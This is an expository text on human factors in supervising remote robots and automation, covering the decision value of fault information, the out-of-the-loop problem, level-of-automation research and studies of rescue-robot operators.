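The same comparison gives the value of any piece of information, which is the expected cost of the best choice without it minus the expected cost when the operator has it before choosing. If every possible answer leads to the same action, the information has no value. The next table applies this to four things the quarry operator might learn.

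| What the operator learns | Expected cost | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the robot tipped | 8.0 | – |
| Whether a leg is broken | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Whether it was a slip | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Whether it is at an edge | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| The exact cause | 3.0 | 5.0 |

A report on the legs is probably the easiest of these for a robot to produce, because it can test its own motors, and the least useful. If the legs are sound, the operator still has to work out whether the problem is a slip or an edge, which call for opposite actions. Knowing about an edge matters most, because the wrong choice there carries a penalty of 20, but it may also be the hardest fact for the robot to supply. An early release of Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide* warns that the four-legged robot cannot detect cliff edges and may walk off them.

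Information also takes time to get, and a fallen robot may not stay where it is. Suppose that waiting does no harm if the robot is on concrete or has a broken leg, but that at an edge the ground is crumbling and each minute adds one unit of expected damage. Before the operator knows the cause, each minute of delay adds 0.3 units on average, so a photograph worth 4.2 units justifies a wait of up to 14 minutes. If the ground crumbles ten times as fast, the limit is under a minute and a half. The operator can avoid some of the delay by sending the technician at once and calling them back if the photograph shows concrete.

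A robot that sends a picture with the alert avoids most of the problem. The difference would be large on Mars, where a signal takes about 4 to 24 minutes each way. An operator who had to ask for a picture after the alert arrived would wait roughly another 8 to 48 minutes for the request to go out and the picture to come back.

### What is missing at each level

The three levels of SA help sort what the quarry operator lacks. At Level 1, perception, the operator doesn't know whether the robot is on its back or its side, what it is lying on or what is next to it. Manufacturers' instructions often depend on these facts. Boston Dynamics advises against self-righting on uneven or slippery surfaces or near other objects. The University of Melbourne's *Advanced Operations*, a guide for users of its robot dog, recommends the "stand-up" command if the robot is in a position to stand, but starts with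 the emergency stop if it has tilted or flipped over.

Understanding the cause and the damage is Level 2, comprehension. They are separate questions, although the example merges them for simplicity. A robot that slipped on concrete may have broken a leg when it landed, and would then need a technician even though the cause was harmless.

At Level 3, projection, the operator needs to know what will happen if the robot stays put and if it moves. If the operator leaves Spot alone, the chance to command it remotely will soon run out, because its battery lasts about three hours with the motors off, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Instructions for Use* (2023). Switching off the motors can also do harm, because a standing robot loses its balance without them and may tip over on a slope. The same manual therefore restricts the emergency stop to people with a full view of the robot and its surroundings.

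A robot may already have some of the facts its alert omits. NAO, a small humanoid robot common in teaching and research, raises an event when it starts to fall. Maxtronics' *Fall manager API* lists the content of that event as a single true-or-false value. *Fall manager*, another page of NAO documentation, explains that the robot braces itself differently for a fall to the front, back, left or right. The software has therefore worked out the direction of the fall, and including it in the event would add a few characters.

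Spot's messages contain more detail. Boston Dynamics' *Faults*, a guide for programmers, describes "behavior faults" that include an identifier, a cause and whether the operator can clear them. The guide also recommends raising only one fault per problem, because a screen full of faults from the same source makes the root cause harder to find. That risk is one reason to test message designs on people.

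### Different faults with the same symptom

The three causes in the quarry are invented, but real rovers also produce identical symptoms for different reasons. *Anecdotes from Rover Field Operations* (Verma, 2000) collects several cases from engineers who had taken rovers into the field. One involved K-9, a NASA test rover whose steering sensors drifted over time. With enough drift, the rover followed a curve when its operators had commanded a straight line. It could do the same with perfect sensors if it was driving across a slope. The gyroscope, which measures turning, registered the curve in both cases, but the inclinometer, which measures tilt, could show whether the rover was on a slope. An engineer who recalibrated the steering without checking the inclinometer might miscalibrate a working sensor.

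*Tele-Assistance for Semi-Autonomous Robots* (Rogers and Murphy, 1993) describes a similar confusion, staged with data from a mobile robot. The robot acted as a security guard, checking whether a cluttered desk area had changed since its last visit. In one test it faced the wrong part of the room, and its sensors gave conflicting evidence about the desk, which the software classed as "high conflict". The robot ran a self-test on the two conflicting sensors in case one was broken, found no fault and called for help. In another test the researchers covered the lens of the black-and-white camera with opaque plastic. The robot added a colour camera, and the software found "high conflict" between the two cameras. The self-test again found no fault, and the robot called for help.

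Both times, the software correctly determined that the sensors were working but disagreed. In the first case, though, the robot needed to turn round, and in the second somebody had to clean a lens or switch cameras. Rogers and Murphy's solution was to show the operator the camera image first, because they thought people could interpret an ordinary picture faster than other sensor data. The image showed the wrong part of the room in the first case and plastic in the second. Rogers and Murphy expected an operator to see the difference quickly, but these tests covered the robot's side of the system and did not time any operators.

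The sensor behind an alert may be wrong. Verma reports that the oil-level sensor on Nomad, a rover that searched for meteorites in Antarctica, often froze, and the generator ran out of oil. The operators could have used a thermometer reading to tell when to distrust the sensor. A tilt sensor can fail too, so there is a fourth possibility in the quarry, that the robot is standing on the road and only the reading is wrong.

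Suppose one alert in ten is false in this way. Ordering a standing robot to self-right throws it to the ground, at a cost of 15, and dragging it away costs 10. The expected cost rises to 9.15 for self-righting and 8.47 for dragging, and stays at 8 for the technician. If the operator knew that the reading was false, the robot could switch to a spare sensor and carry on at no cost. Knowing the cause in every case would bring the expected cost down to 2.7, so the value of perfect information rises from 5.0 to 5.3.

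A photograph from the robot's camera would usually expose a false alert, since the scene would appear sideways if the robot were on its side, but it is less reliable for smaller angles. Talke, Kelley and colleagues (2014), who worked on robots for jobs such as bomb disposal, point out that a camera fixed to the body tilts with it, so the ground can look level when the robot is close to tipping. The operator needs a known upright in the picture, such as a lamp post, or a second tilt reading to compare.

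### When a bare alert is enough

An operator may not need to know why a robot fell if it can simply get up. Boston Dynamics' *Guidelines for Robust Payload Design* says that Spot "can usually right itself upon command when it falls", unless equipment on its back gets in the way. Suppose 90% of falls at the quarry were harmless slips, 6% happened at an edge and 4% involved a broken leg. The average loss from self-righting would then be 2.5, and knowing the cause would reduce it by only 1.1. The operator should then tell the robot to right itself without investigating, and accept that six falls in a hundred end with it rolling down a bank. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on who might be below.

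A bare alert is enough when one recovery is best for every cause. If the technician were stationed beside the road and sending them cost only 1, the operator could send them every time and would gain nothing from a diagnosis. If sending them cost 2, perfect information would be worth 0.5. Some first responses also suit nearly every fall and need no operator. NAO puts itself into a protective posture, and Spot cuts power to its motors as soon as it detects a fall, to limit the damage and avoid further stumbling. These responses deal with the impact but don't settle how to get the robot back to work.

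The objection is also right if the robot can try something harmless first. Suppose that trying to self-right carried a loss of 1 everywhere, worked after a slip, and otherwise left the robot as it was. The operator would always try it. From a failed attempt, the operator would learn that the cause was an edge or a broken leg, as the photograph would have shown, and would then drag the robot clear for an expected loss of 6.6. The expected total is 1 + 0.5 × 6.6 = 4.3, not much worse than the 3.8 with the photograph. But self-righting carries a loss of 20 at the quarry's edges, and Boston Dynamics' warnings about uneven ground suggest that it is not harmless for real robots either. A better first try might be to move each leg slightly and measure the resistance, as long as the ground can bear it.

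Sometimes adding detail to an alert does not help the operator. Hyperion, a solar-powered rover that Verma helped to develop, had such a large panel that it tipped over in high winds. Its monitoring software correctly detected that the roll angle had passed the limit, but Verma calls this "useless" because the rover could not recover by itself and a remote operator could not help it. Knowing the cause would again have zero value, since the operator would do the same thing whatever it was. Verma concludes that detecting a fault is worthless unless someone can prevent or correct it, which is fair as long as "someone" includes a person who can travel to the robot. A person who has to fetch a rover from the Arctic benefits from knowing that it needs fetching and which spare parts to bring.

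### A warning before the fall

An early enough warning can prevent a failure, so that the operator never has to choose how to recover from it. In 1994 the walking robot Dante II climbed down into the crater of Mount Spurr, a volcano in Alaska. On the way out, its remote operator, who had many readings to follow, didn't notice that only one rear leg was touching the steep ground. When the robot shifted its weight, that leg slipped and Dante II fell on its side. Verma reports that it couldn't right itself and that a helicopter had to rescue it. A message after the fall would not have helped the operator, but a warning about the rear legs a minute earlier might have prevented the fall.

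*Teleoperated Ground Vehicle Rollover Prevention via Haptic Feedback* (Steadman, Stubbs and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of an early warning with one volunteer, who drove a simulated vehicle over a hilly course. Software estimated how close a wheel was to lifting off from the vehicle's weight, width, centre of gravity, and measured roll and sideways acceleration. With a full view of the vehicle, the driver kept all the wheels on the ground. With no view and no warning, wheels lifted repeatedly, and the driver didn't know it for a third to a half of the run (the paper gives both figures). In the last run, the screen stayed hidden until a strap squeezed the driver's fingers, which happened once. The driver then looked, steered to safer ground and avoided a rollover.

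The squeeze contained no more detail than "robot tipped", yet it was enough, although one person on a familiar course is weak evidence. The driver could look at the vehicle as soon as the warning came, and before a rollover, steering towards flatter ground is the right response to most causes. Talke and colleagues also found that warnings gave operators more time to correct a robot that was about to tip. Their system could also carry out an expert driver's evasive manoeuvres by itself. They had good reason to concentrate on prevention, since attempts at self-righting often fail on such robots and are likely to damage the arm.

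Many falls come too soon after the warning for a person to act on it. In *Hierarchical Multi-Channel Tip-Over Prediction via Isolated Temporal Models for Planetary Rover Safety*, Shete, Domínguez and Kirchner (2026) drove the Asguard rover over slopes, rocks, sand and artificial craters, and recorded its acceleration and rotation a hundred times a second. They trained one neural network to recognise the gradual build-up to a fall. A second, trained on the rover's normal motion, predicted the next reading and raised an alarm when the real one differed too much, as it would after a sudden slip. The system combines the two networks' outputs into a risk score, weighted 0.85 to the first and 0.15 to the second. Either the score or the second network alone can trigger the brakes.

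The system predicted 121 of 124 tip-overs in recordings held back from training, with a median lead time of 1.82 seconds. The rover needs about 0.5 seconds to stop, which leaves about 1.3 seconds. That is little time for an operator on Earth to notice a warning, let alone understand it, and no time for one supervising a rover on Mars, so the brake has to be automatic. The 1.3 seconds may be an overestimate, because the lead time is measured from the first alert of any kind, and some first alerts are only cautions that don't trigger the brake. The recordings also can't show how many of the 121 falls braking would have prevented, because the rover fell each time.

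Earlier warnings are possible, but Shete and colleagues found that settings with longer lead times produced more false alarms. Motion sensors alone can't always distinguish a rough patch that the rover would have survived from the start of a fall, and braking at every rough patch would slow the rover down. Shete and colleagues tested one rover on the kinds of terrain it had trained on, so the figures may be worse elsewhere. *Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran and Grizzle, 2025) reports no false alarms from a system that predicts when a two-legged robot will fall, but the robots in its tests were standing still, which makes normal motion much easier to define.

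When the brake fails to prevent a fall, the warning can still help with the recovery. In Shete and colleagues' design, a slow rise in the first network's output suggests that the ground was getting steadily worse, and a jump in the second network's error suggests a slip, an impact or a loss of support. Neither signal would prove the cause, but a robot could send both with the words "robot tipped". The quarry operator would then have some evidence about this particular fall as well as the averages of past ones.

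## The 1995 experiment on people who watch automation

The operator in the quarry lacked information because the robot never sent it. In the out-of-the-loop problem, people who supervise automation can be slow to take over when it fails, even with every reading on the screen, because they have been watching the work instead of doing it.

### What automation leaves for the operator

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem before Endsley had published a theory of SA. She wrote about process plants, where a computer runs normal operation and a person takes over when something goes wrong. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave the operator whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which in practice often means handling failures. Someone who used to control the plant all day now controls it only during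 failures, without the practice needed to handle them.

Manual skill fades when people don't use it. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has monitored for a long time may have become inexperienced again. After taking over, this person also struggles to tell whether the original fault or their own clumsy correction caused a swing.

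Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people recall it more easily when they use it often. They also learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack their skills.

Even a fully skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over at once doesn't get that time, and neither does a person whom a driverless vehicle contacts only when it needs help.

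Telling operators to watch more carefully won't solve this. Bainbridge cites laboratory work in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. The classic remedy was to make operators log the readings, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

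Her paper argues from other people's experiments and some industry experience. It gives good reasons to expect that a person who has been watching automation will take over badly, but rusty skills, wandering attention or a poor grasp of the situation could each explain this. An experiment twelve years later helped to separate these causes.

### Choosing a route with an expert system

Endsley and Esin Kiris published the experiment in 1995 as *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They asked students to choose routes for a car journey under five conditions, each with a different level of help from an expert system, which is software that applies stored rules to recommend a decision.

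| Level of automation | What the expert system did | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | Chose the route |
| Decision support | Recommended a route | Chose, and could ignore the advice |
| Consensual | Selected a route | Had to agree before the system acted |
| Monitored | Selected a route and acted on it | Could veto the choice |
| Full automation | Selected a route and acted on it | Watched |

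The expert system then failed, and the students had to choose by themselves. Endsley and Kiris measured how long they took to decide and used SAGAT-style questions to find out what they knew about the situation.

After the failure, students who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually. Their SA was also lower. SA dropped less at intermediate levels of automation, where students still had a part in the decision. The loss appeared only at Level 2 SA, comprehension. At Level 1, perception, students who had watched the system reported the data about as well as those who had made every choice themselves.

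This pattern makes some explanations of the delay less likely. If the watchers had stopped paying attention, they should have missed or forgotten data, which would have lowered their Level 1 scores. They had no second task to distract them, and their workload ratings did not differ reliably between conditions. The system stopped helping altogether, so they didn't have to spot a subtle error in its advice. A laboratory experiment is also too short for much skill to fade. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which the watchers took in the data without working out what it meant for the choice of route.

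The difference is easy to miss in ordinary life. A passenger on a long drive may know that the northern road is shorter and that the radio reported heavy traffic on it. But if the driver falls ill, the passenger still has to work out whether the shorter distance makes up for the traffic, which the driver had already done.

The result is discouraging for designers of alarm screens. A common way to check whether operators are keeping up is to ask them for the current readings, and Endsley and Kiris's watchers would have passed. Repeating the readings in larger type would not have helped them much.

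The experiment may have found no difference at Level 1 because the data were simple enough for anyone to remember. A supervisor with six ships or a hundred alarms may well lose track of the readings too. The two measures that Endsley and Kiris connect, comprehension and decision speed, also overlap somewhat. Answering a Level 2 question about a route is close to making the decision itself, so people who had just made such decisions were bound to find the question easier. It is therefore not very surprising that low comprehension went with slow decisions. The experiment shows that both follow from handing over the choice, but not that a display which restored comprehension would also have restored speed.

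### Why watching leaves people unprepared

Endsley and Kiris discuss several routes from automation to poor SA, and outside their laboratory more than one can operate at once.

Lapses of vigilance depend heavily on what else the person could be doing. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies by Joost de Winter and colleagues, compares cruise control that keeps the car's distance from the one ahead with systems that also steer. With either system, drivers could have better situation awareness than in manual driving if they had a reason to look for things on the road, but their awareness was worse when they turned to other tasks. The systems that also steer gave drivers far more opportunity to do other tasks.

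Later studies of partially automated cars disagree. Some found a marked increase in glances away from the road. Some found that automation worsened drivers' mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, set out to combine these studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies.

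Part of the confusion comes from the term "out of the loop", which driving researchers used liberally, according to Merat and colleagues (2019), a working group on vehicle automation. They proposed reserving it for people who are not monitoring the situation, and calling someone who monitors without controlling the vehicle "on the loop". By that definition, Endsley and Kiris's students were on the loop the whole time but were still slow, so monitoring alone is not enough.

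Overreliance differs from inattention because a person may look at the right display and still accept the automation's answer. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues studied this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), using a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed its faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, some participants followed it. Some of them had not checked all the relevant readings, others had seen contradictory readings and discounted them, and a third group appeared to have looked at the contradictory readings without taking them in. The third group's error resembles what happened to the route-watchers, who looked at the data without updating their understanding.

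Memory research gives some support to the case for passive processing. People remember words better when they produce them than when they only read them, which psychologists call the generation effect. Choosing an action probably works in a similar way, because a person has to compare the options and think about their consequences, while someone who only approves a choice can skip that work. Bainbridge also argued that operators who follow advice react more slowly, and in a less integrated way, than operators who generate the sequence of actions themselves.

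The remaining problem is poor feedback, because automation can hide signs that a manual operator would have felt or seen. Suppose a tank has a growing leak and a controller keeps its level constant by opening the inlet valve further each hour. The level reading stays normal until the valve is fully open, and then the tank starts to empty. An operator turning the valve by hand would have noticed the extra turns. Bainbridge describes this effect as camouflage, and recommends that automatic systems monitor unusual movements of their own variables and fail obviously. Her advice suits remote monitoring particularly well, because a distant supervisor can't hear, smell or feel the trouble that a steady reading hides.

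### How much should a machine decide?

If taking part in decisions protects SA, there may be an ideal amount of automation between manual control and full automation. Endsley and Kiris's results suggested this, and Endsley later looked for that amount with her student David Kaber, an engineer.

They reported their largest early test in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They divided a control task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, then shared these functions between person and computer in ten ways. Thirty people worked through simulated trials in which the automation failed several times. Having the computer carry out actions helped most while everything worked, but taking people out of that step hurt their recovery after a failure. SA was higher when the computer selected the option. This is nearly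 the opposite of the 1995 result and counts against any simple rule that people must make the choice to understand the situation. The 1999 task was faster and more demanding, so perhaps automating the selection gave people time to look around.

In 2000, Kaber, Emrah Onal and Endsley tested levels of automation for a remotely operated robot and did find the expected drawback. More automation went with lower workload, but also with lower situation awareness and somewhat worse performance when the person had to take over. The two findings are hard to combine in one scale from "less automation" to "more".

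In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens published a more useful description, which divides automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A system may do a lot at one stage and very little at another. In the quarry, the alert "robot tipped" comes from automation that gathers information. A message that the robot has fallen at the edge of a bank requires analysis. "Drag it clear" would be a selected action, and a second robot that set off to do the dragging would also be carrying out that action.

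In 2001 Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared the two middle stages in a flight simulator. Pilots flew through ice with either a status display, which told them where ice had formed, or a command display, which told them what to do about it. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots performed worse than with no aid, especially with the command display. Pilots following a wrong command had less reason to form their own view of the ice, whereas those with a wrong status report still had to choose a response and had some chance of noticing that the aircraft's behaviour didn't match the report.

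### Eighteen studies together

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Manzey and Huiyang Li combined 18 studies that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They were testing the prediction that more automation improves performance while it works and makes performance worse after it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

Few of the studies reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues used rankings. Within each study they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, ranked the same conditions by performance, and treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then computed Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. In the version that allows for ties in performance, it is

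τ = (C − D) / √(N × M),

where C is the number of pairs of conditions in which more automation went with a better result, D is the number in which it went with a worse one, N is the number of all pairs and M is the number of pairs without a tie. Endsley and Kiris's five conditions make ten pairs. If three of the conditions tie with one another, three pairs are ties, and if the other seven all favour less automation, τ is −7 / √(10 × 7), or −0.84. That is the value Onnasch and colleagues give for the experiment, both for performance after the failure and for SA.

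Averaging the correlations across studies gave the following results. The p-values are one-tailed, which means that they count only evidence in the predicted direction.

| Measure | Studies | Average τ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | < 0.001 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |

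The benefit in routine work is well supported. The harm to SA and to performance after failure is less certain than many later citations suggest, and Onnasch and colleagues advise caution about the SA result. Five of the 11 studies found that SA fell with more automation, four found no effect and two, both by Endsley and Kaber, found that it rose. Without Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the same test gives average correlations of −0.27 for performance after failure and −0.24 for SA, neither of which is significant at the usual 5% level. A conclusion that depends on one experiment with students is fragile, even allowing for the fact that removing any supportive study weakens a result.

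The evidence is also thinnest for real operators, because students took part in all but four of the studies. One of the exceptions, a 2005 study of air traffic controllers, found that the degree of automation had no effect on any of the measures. The most worrying result for remote machines came from a study of a simulated robotic arm, in which Li, Wickens and colleagues found that each increase in automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but also reduced SA.

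Onnasch and colleagues also looked at six studies comparing automation that analyses information with automation that selects an action. In these studies, the average correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, far stronger than in the full set. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable once the automation chooses actions for them, and that operators who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. This has become the paper's most influential practical lesson. However, only two of the six studies measured performance after a failure, and both came from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin, so the −0.90 deserves little weight. The advice still seems sensible, because the icing experiment is consistent with it and the generation effect offers a plausible reason for it.

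### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that any of this applied to professionals who run complicated plants. Skraaning worked at Norway's Halden reactor project, which tests control-room designs on simulators with real operators. In their 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*, they reviewed experiments on automation dating back to 1997.

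Jamieson and Skraaning tested the lumberjack effect directly in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Expert operators worked in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the whole control room and the plant's behaviour. They tested the plant's pressure relief system using a computerised procedure system, which had a manual version and three increasingly automated versions. During the scenario, a valve failed to close. Operators with more automation handled the failure no worse, and their SA was better. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

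Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation fails, for example by suggesting a wrong step. In the simulator, the valve failed while the procedure system kept working, so it would not be surprising if a better assistant helped operators deal with the fault.

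This is their strongest objection, and it shows why the nuclear study matters for remote machines. When a robot falls over and its software reports the fall correctly, the machine has failed but the automation that informs the operator still works. The quarry is therefore closer to the nuclear scenario than to Endsley and Kiris's experiment. More automated analysis might help the operator there, at least until the analysis is wrong. But in an autonomous robot, one fault can cause both kinds of failure. If a bad tilt sensor makes the robot fall, the explanation sent to the operator may be based on data from the same sensor.

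Wickens and colleagues also object to the SA measure, which asked operators how important various plant readings were in a given state. An operator can know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The criticism is fair, because the measure may have picked up general knowledge of the plant, whereas SAGAT tests knowledge of its current state. Another gap is that Jamieson and Skraaning didn't compare routine performance, so they measured only one side of the trade-off. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference after the failure.

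The operators had rated their own out-of-the-loop problems as worse with more automation. Wickens and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that Jamieson and Skraaning should have given these ratings more weight. Self-ratings are a poor guide to what people know, and professionals may well have shared the common belief that automation makes people passive. Still, designers can learn something from operators who say they feel out of touch.

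Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning go further in their response to Kaber, who had defended models based on levels of automation. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory results cannot predict how people will perform in them. They would prefer to study complex workplaces directly and derive design principles from what they find. That may be right for nuclear plants, but it leaves designers with little guidance for workplaces that nobody has studied yet.

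Evidence from another control room is similarly mixed. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues compared three levels of automation in railway signalling, from signallers setting every route to software setting routes from the timetable. Workload fell as automation increased, during both disruption and normal running, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. However, the disruption affected only the trains, not the route-setting software, so Wickens's objection would apply here too.

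### Reliable machines and unprepared supervisors

Endsley returned to the problem in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), which models how people oversee autonomous systems. As a system becomes more reliable and handles more situations, its supervisor has less reason to monitor it, trusts it more and knows less about what it is doing. The supervisor is then less likely to be able to take over in the situations it cannot handle. Endsley calls this the "automation conundrum". The model links these effects to design choices, such as how clearly the interface explains the system's state, how much of the decision stays with the person, and whether the division of work changes over time.

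More reliable machines do not resolve the conundrum, because they fail less often and so give people less practice at handling failures. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of Bainbridge's argument in three fields, similarly concluded that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more dependable.

Automating more may still be right. If a machine fails once a year instead of once a day, a slower recovery can be acceptable. This depends on how much harm each failure does and how much worse the person handles it, and neither can be estimated from the meta-analysis because it kept only the order of the results. A ten-second delay that does little harm when choosing a road could be fatal on an aircraft close to the ground.

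To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge suggests letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator if that idea seems laughable. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wants training for extreme situations to teach general problem-solving instead of fixed responses. She also finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the control room to provide intelligence.

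Practice maintains an operator's skill, but the operator still won't know what a particular machine has been doing for the last hour. Someone who supervises twenty reliable robots can't take part in all their decisions, so it is hardly possible to keep them involved throughout, as Onnasch and colleagues recommend. When a robot fails, that supervisor will often know almost nothing about the failure. Bainbridge's manual operators spent at least a quarter of an hour getting a feel for the process before they touched the controls. A remote operator needs a recent history of the machine that takes seconds to understand, and the machine needs to stay safe in the meantime.

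## Rescue robots and operators who cannot see them

The operator of a rescue robot rarely has time to catch up on that history, because victims may die while the operator works out what is going on. The robot goes into a collapsed building because people can't safely enter, and the operator has usually never seen the inside. Since robots searched the rubble of the World Trade Center in 2001, researchers have watched operators at training exercises and competitions and counted what goes wrong.

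### What a camera leaves out

Most of these operators steer by video, which gives them a narrow view. Someone standing in a room sees almost everything in front of them and to both sides, and can turn their head to see the rest. A camera with a 60-degree lens shows a strip about 58 cm wide at half a metre, so a robot 60 cm wide can catch a corner on something that was never in the picture.

Depth and scale are hard to judge because a single camera records only angles. A brick 10 cm high and one metre away looks as tall on screen as a block 30 cm high and three metres away, though a small robot may be able to climb only the brick. Operators usually judge size from familiar objects, and after a fire or an explosion few objects look familiar. Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, interviewed 16 people who work with robots,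 some of whom described such mistakes. One misjudged the depth while guiding a robot to open a door at a mock nuclear accident site, and made several useless movements. Another couldn't understand why a robot kept trying to go in one direction, because the area was bigger than it looked on screen.

The operator also loses the sense of tilt, since a camera fixed to the robot leans with it. Scholtz, Young and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue*, watched teams at a robot rescue competition, where operators had to estimate the steepness of a ramp from subtle visual cues. The operators couldn't feel a wheel spin or a bumper touch a wall, so they inferred that the robot was stuck if the picture stayed the same while they were telling it to move. Some listened for the motors revving, which wouldn't work at a noisy disaster site.

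An operator also has to remember where the camera is pointing. If it points left, the picture may show a clear path, but the robot will not take that path when it drives forward. Scholtz and colleagues had seen operators at other competitions fail to navigate because they didn't realise which way the camera faced.

Instruments can replace much of what is missing. A gauge can show tilt, a laser can measure distance and a symbol can mark the camera's direction. But a remote operator has to look at each reading in turn and combine them, while a person in the room takes all of this in without trying. The readings also depend on the radio link. One person whom Senaratne and colleagues interviewed said that when the link failed, their awareness of the robot was "null and void".

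### Counting what operators miss

At a disaster-response exercise in Miami, researchers classified 272 statements that robot operators made to their teammates. Of these, 54% concerned situation awareness at Levels 1 and 2: 38% were about the robot's state and how it was situated in its surroundings, 13% about the environment, and 3% about the information gathered so far. Operators talked much less about where to drive (21%) or how to organise the search (16%).

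How much operators talk about a task is an imperfect measure of the effort it takes, because people ask about what puzzles them and may steer in silence. But *LASSOing HRI*, by Drury, Keyes and Yanco, cites an earlier finding that supports the same conclusion. Even during a timed search, operators spent an average of 30% of their time solely on gaining or regaining situation awareness.

The Miami operators with good SA talked more to the person handling the robot's cable and to other teammates, but there were too few operators to tell whether the talking improved their SA. The cable handlers mostly gave driving instructions, although the operators seemed to want information. An operator told to turn left still doesn't know what the robot has hit. Pilots in the icing experiment had a similar problem with the command display.

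Scholtz and colleagues counted incidents instead of statements. An incident was a moment when a robot could have damaged itself, a victim or its surroundings. They reviewed videos of 12 runs through a mock disaster site by the top three teams at RoboCup 2003, a robotics competition in Padua. Each team had one operator, who drove the robots by remote control.

| Type of incident | Team A | Team B | Team C | All |
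|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle hindered the robot | 6 | 9 | 11 | 26 |
| The robot slid, slipped or bumped into something | 4 | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| The robot was unstable, on its side or damaged | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 15 | 12 | 26 | 53 |

In many of the obstacle incidents, the robot was stuck or tangled and the operator couldn't tell what was holding it. Some robots could still move with debris caught in their mechanism, and might have hit a wall or a victim with it.

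Scholtz and colleagues attributed every incident to the operator's poor awareness of the robot. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because their scheme left almost no alternative. Three of the other four categories couldn't apply to a single operator driving robots with no autonomy. The fourth, awareness of the overall mission, was easy to maintain in a simple search. An incident caused by a slippery ramp or clumsy driving would have fallen into the same category as one caused by a poor view. The incident count is also probably too low, since the two people who reviewed the runs both spotted only 71% of the incidents.

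Team B's operator had the least information on the screen and the fewest incidents. This may be because the team's robot was unusually good at getting over obstacles, but it also had a camera pointing straight down that showed its body and a few inches of ground around it. Team A's operator got through extremely tight spaces by pointing a camera at the front wheels and lining them up with obstacles. Team C's camera showed every direction but did not help its operator steer. For tight spaces, a view that includes the robot's own body may be more useful than a wide one, although a comparison of three teams with different robots is not enough to establish this.

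Drury and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having eight search-and-rescue experts each use two displays with similar robots. One display centered on a large three-dimensional map, and the other on a large video picture. The researchers classified what the experts said as they worked. With the video display, 29.3% of remarks showed good awareness of the robot's surroundings, compared with 12% for the map. The experts also showed better awareness of what the robot was doing when they used the video display.

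Drury and colleagues concluded that the map was better for knowing the robot's location and status. The remarks give some support for this on status, but hardly any on location. Remarks showing good awareness of location made up 15% of the total with the map and 14.1% with the video, while remarks showing poor awareness made up 18% with the map and 14.1% with the video. There were about a hundred remarks for each display, so these differences amount to a few remarks.

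Two incidents from these runs show that the same symptom can require different recoveries. In one, the robot would not turn because of an obstacle that the operator couldn't see. In the other, an operator insisted that the robot would fit through a gap, unaware that its safe mode was stopping it. The first operator needed to move the robot away from the obstacle and the second needed to change the mode, but both knew only that the robot wasn't moving.

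### The 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge

In 2015 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the finals of a competition for disaster robots. Each robot had an hour to drive a car, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, use a drill, cross rubble or debris, and climb stairs. Its operators controlled it remotely over a connection that was often very slow.

*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects the teams' own accounts of what went wrong. Operators on all of the top six teams made major errors, which led to falls, resets, long delays or failed tasks. Most of the humanoid robots fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got back up. Hurrying caused problems for the operators, but Atkeson and colleagues found no sign that any robot had lost its balance from moving too fast, as some people had suspected.

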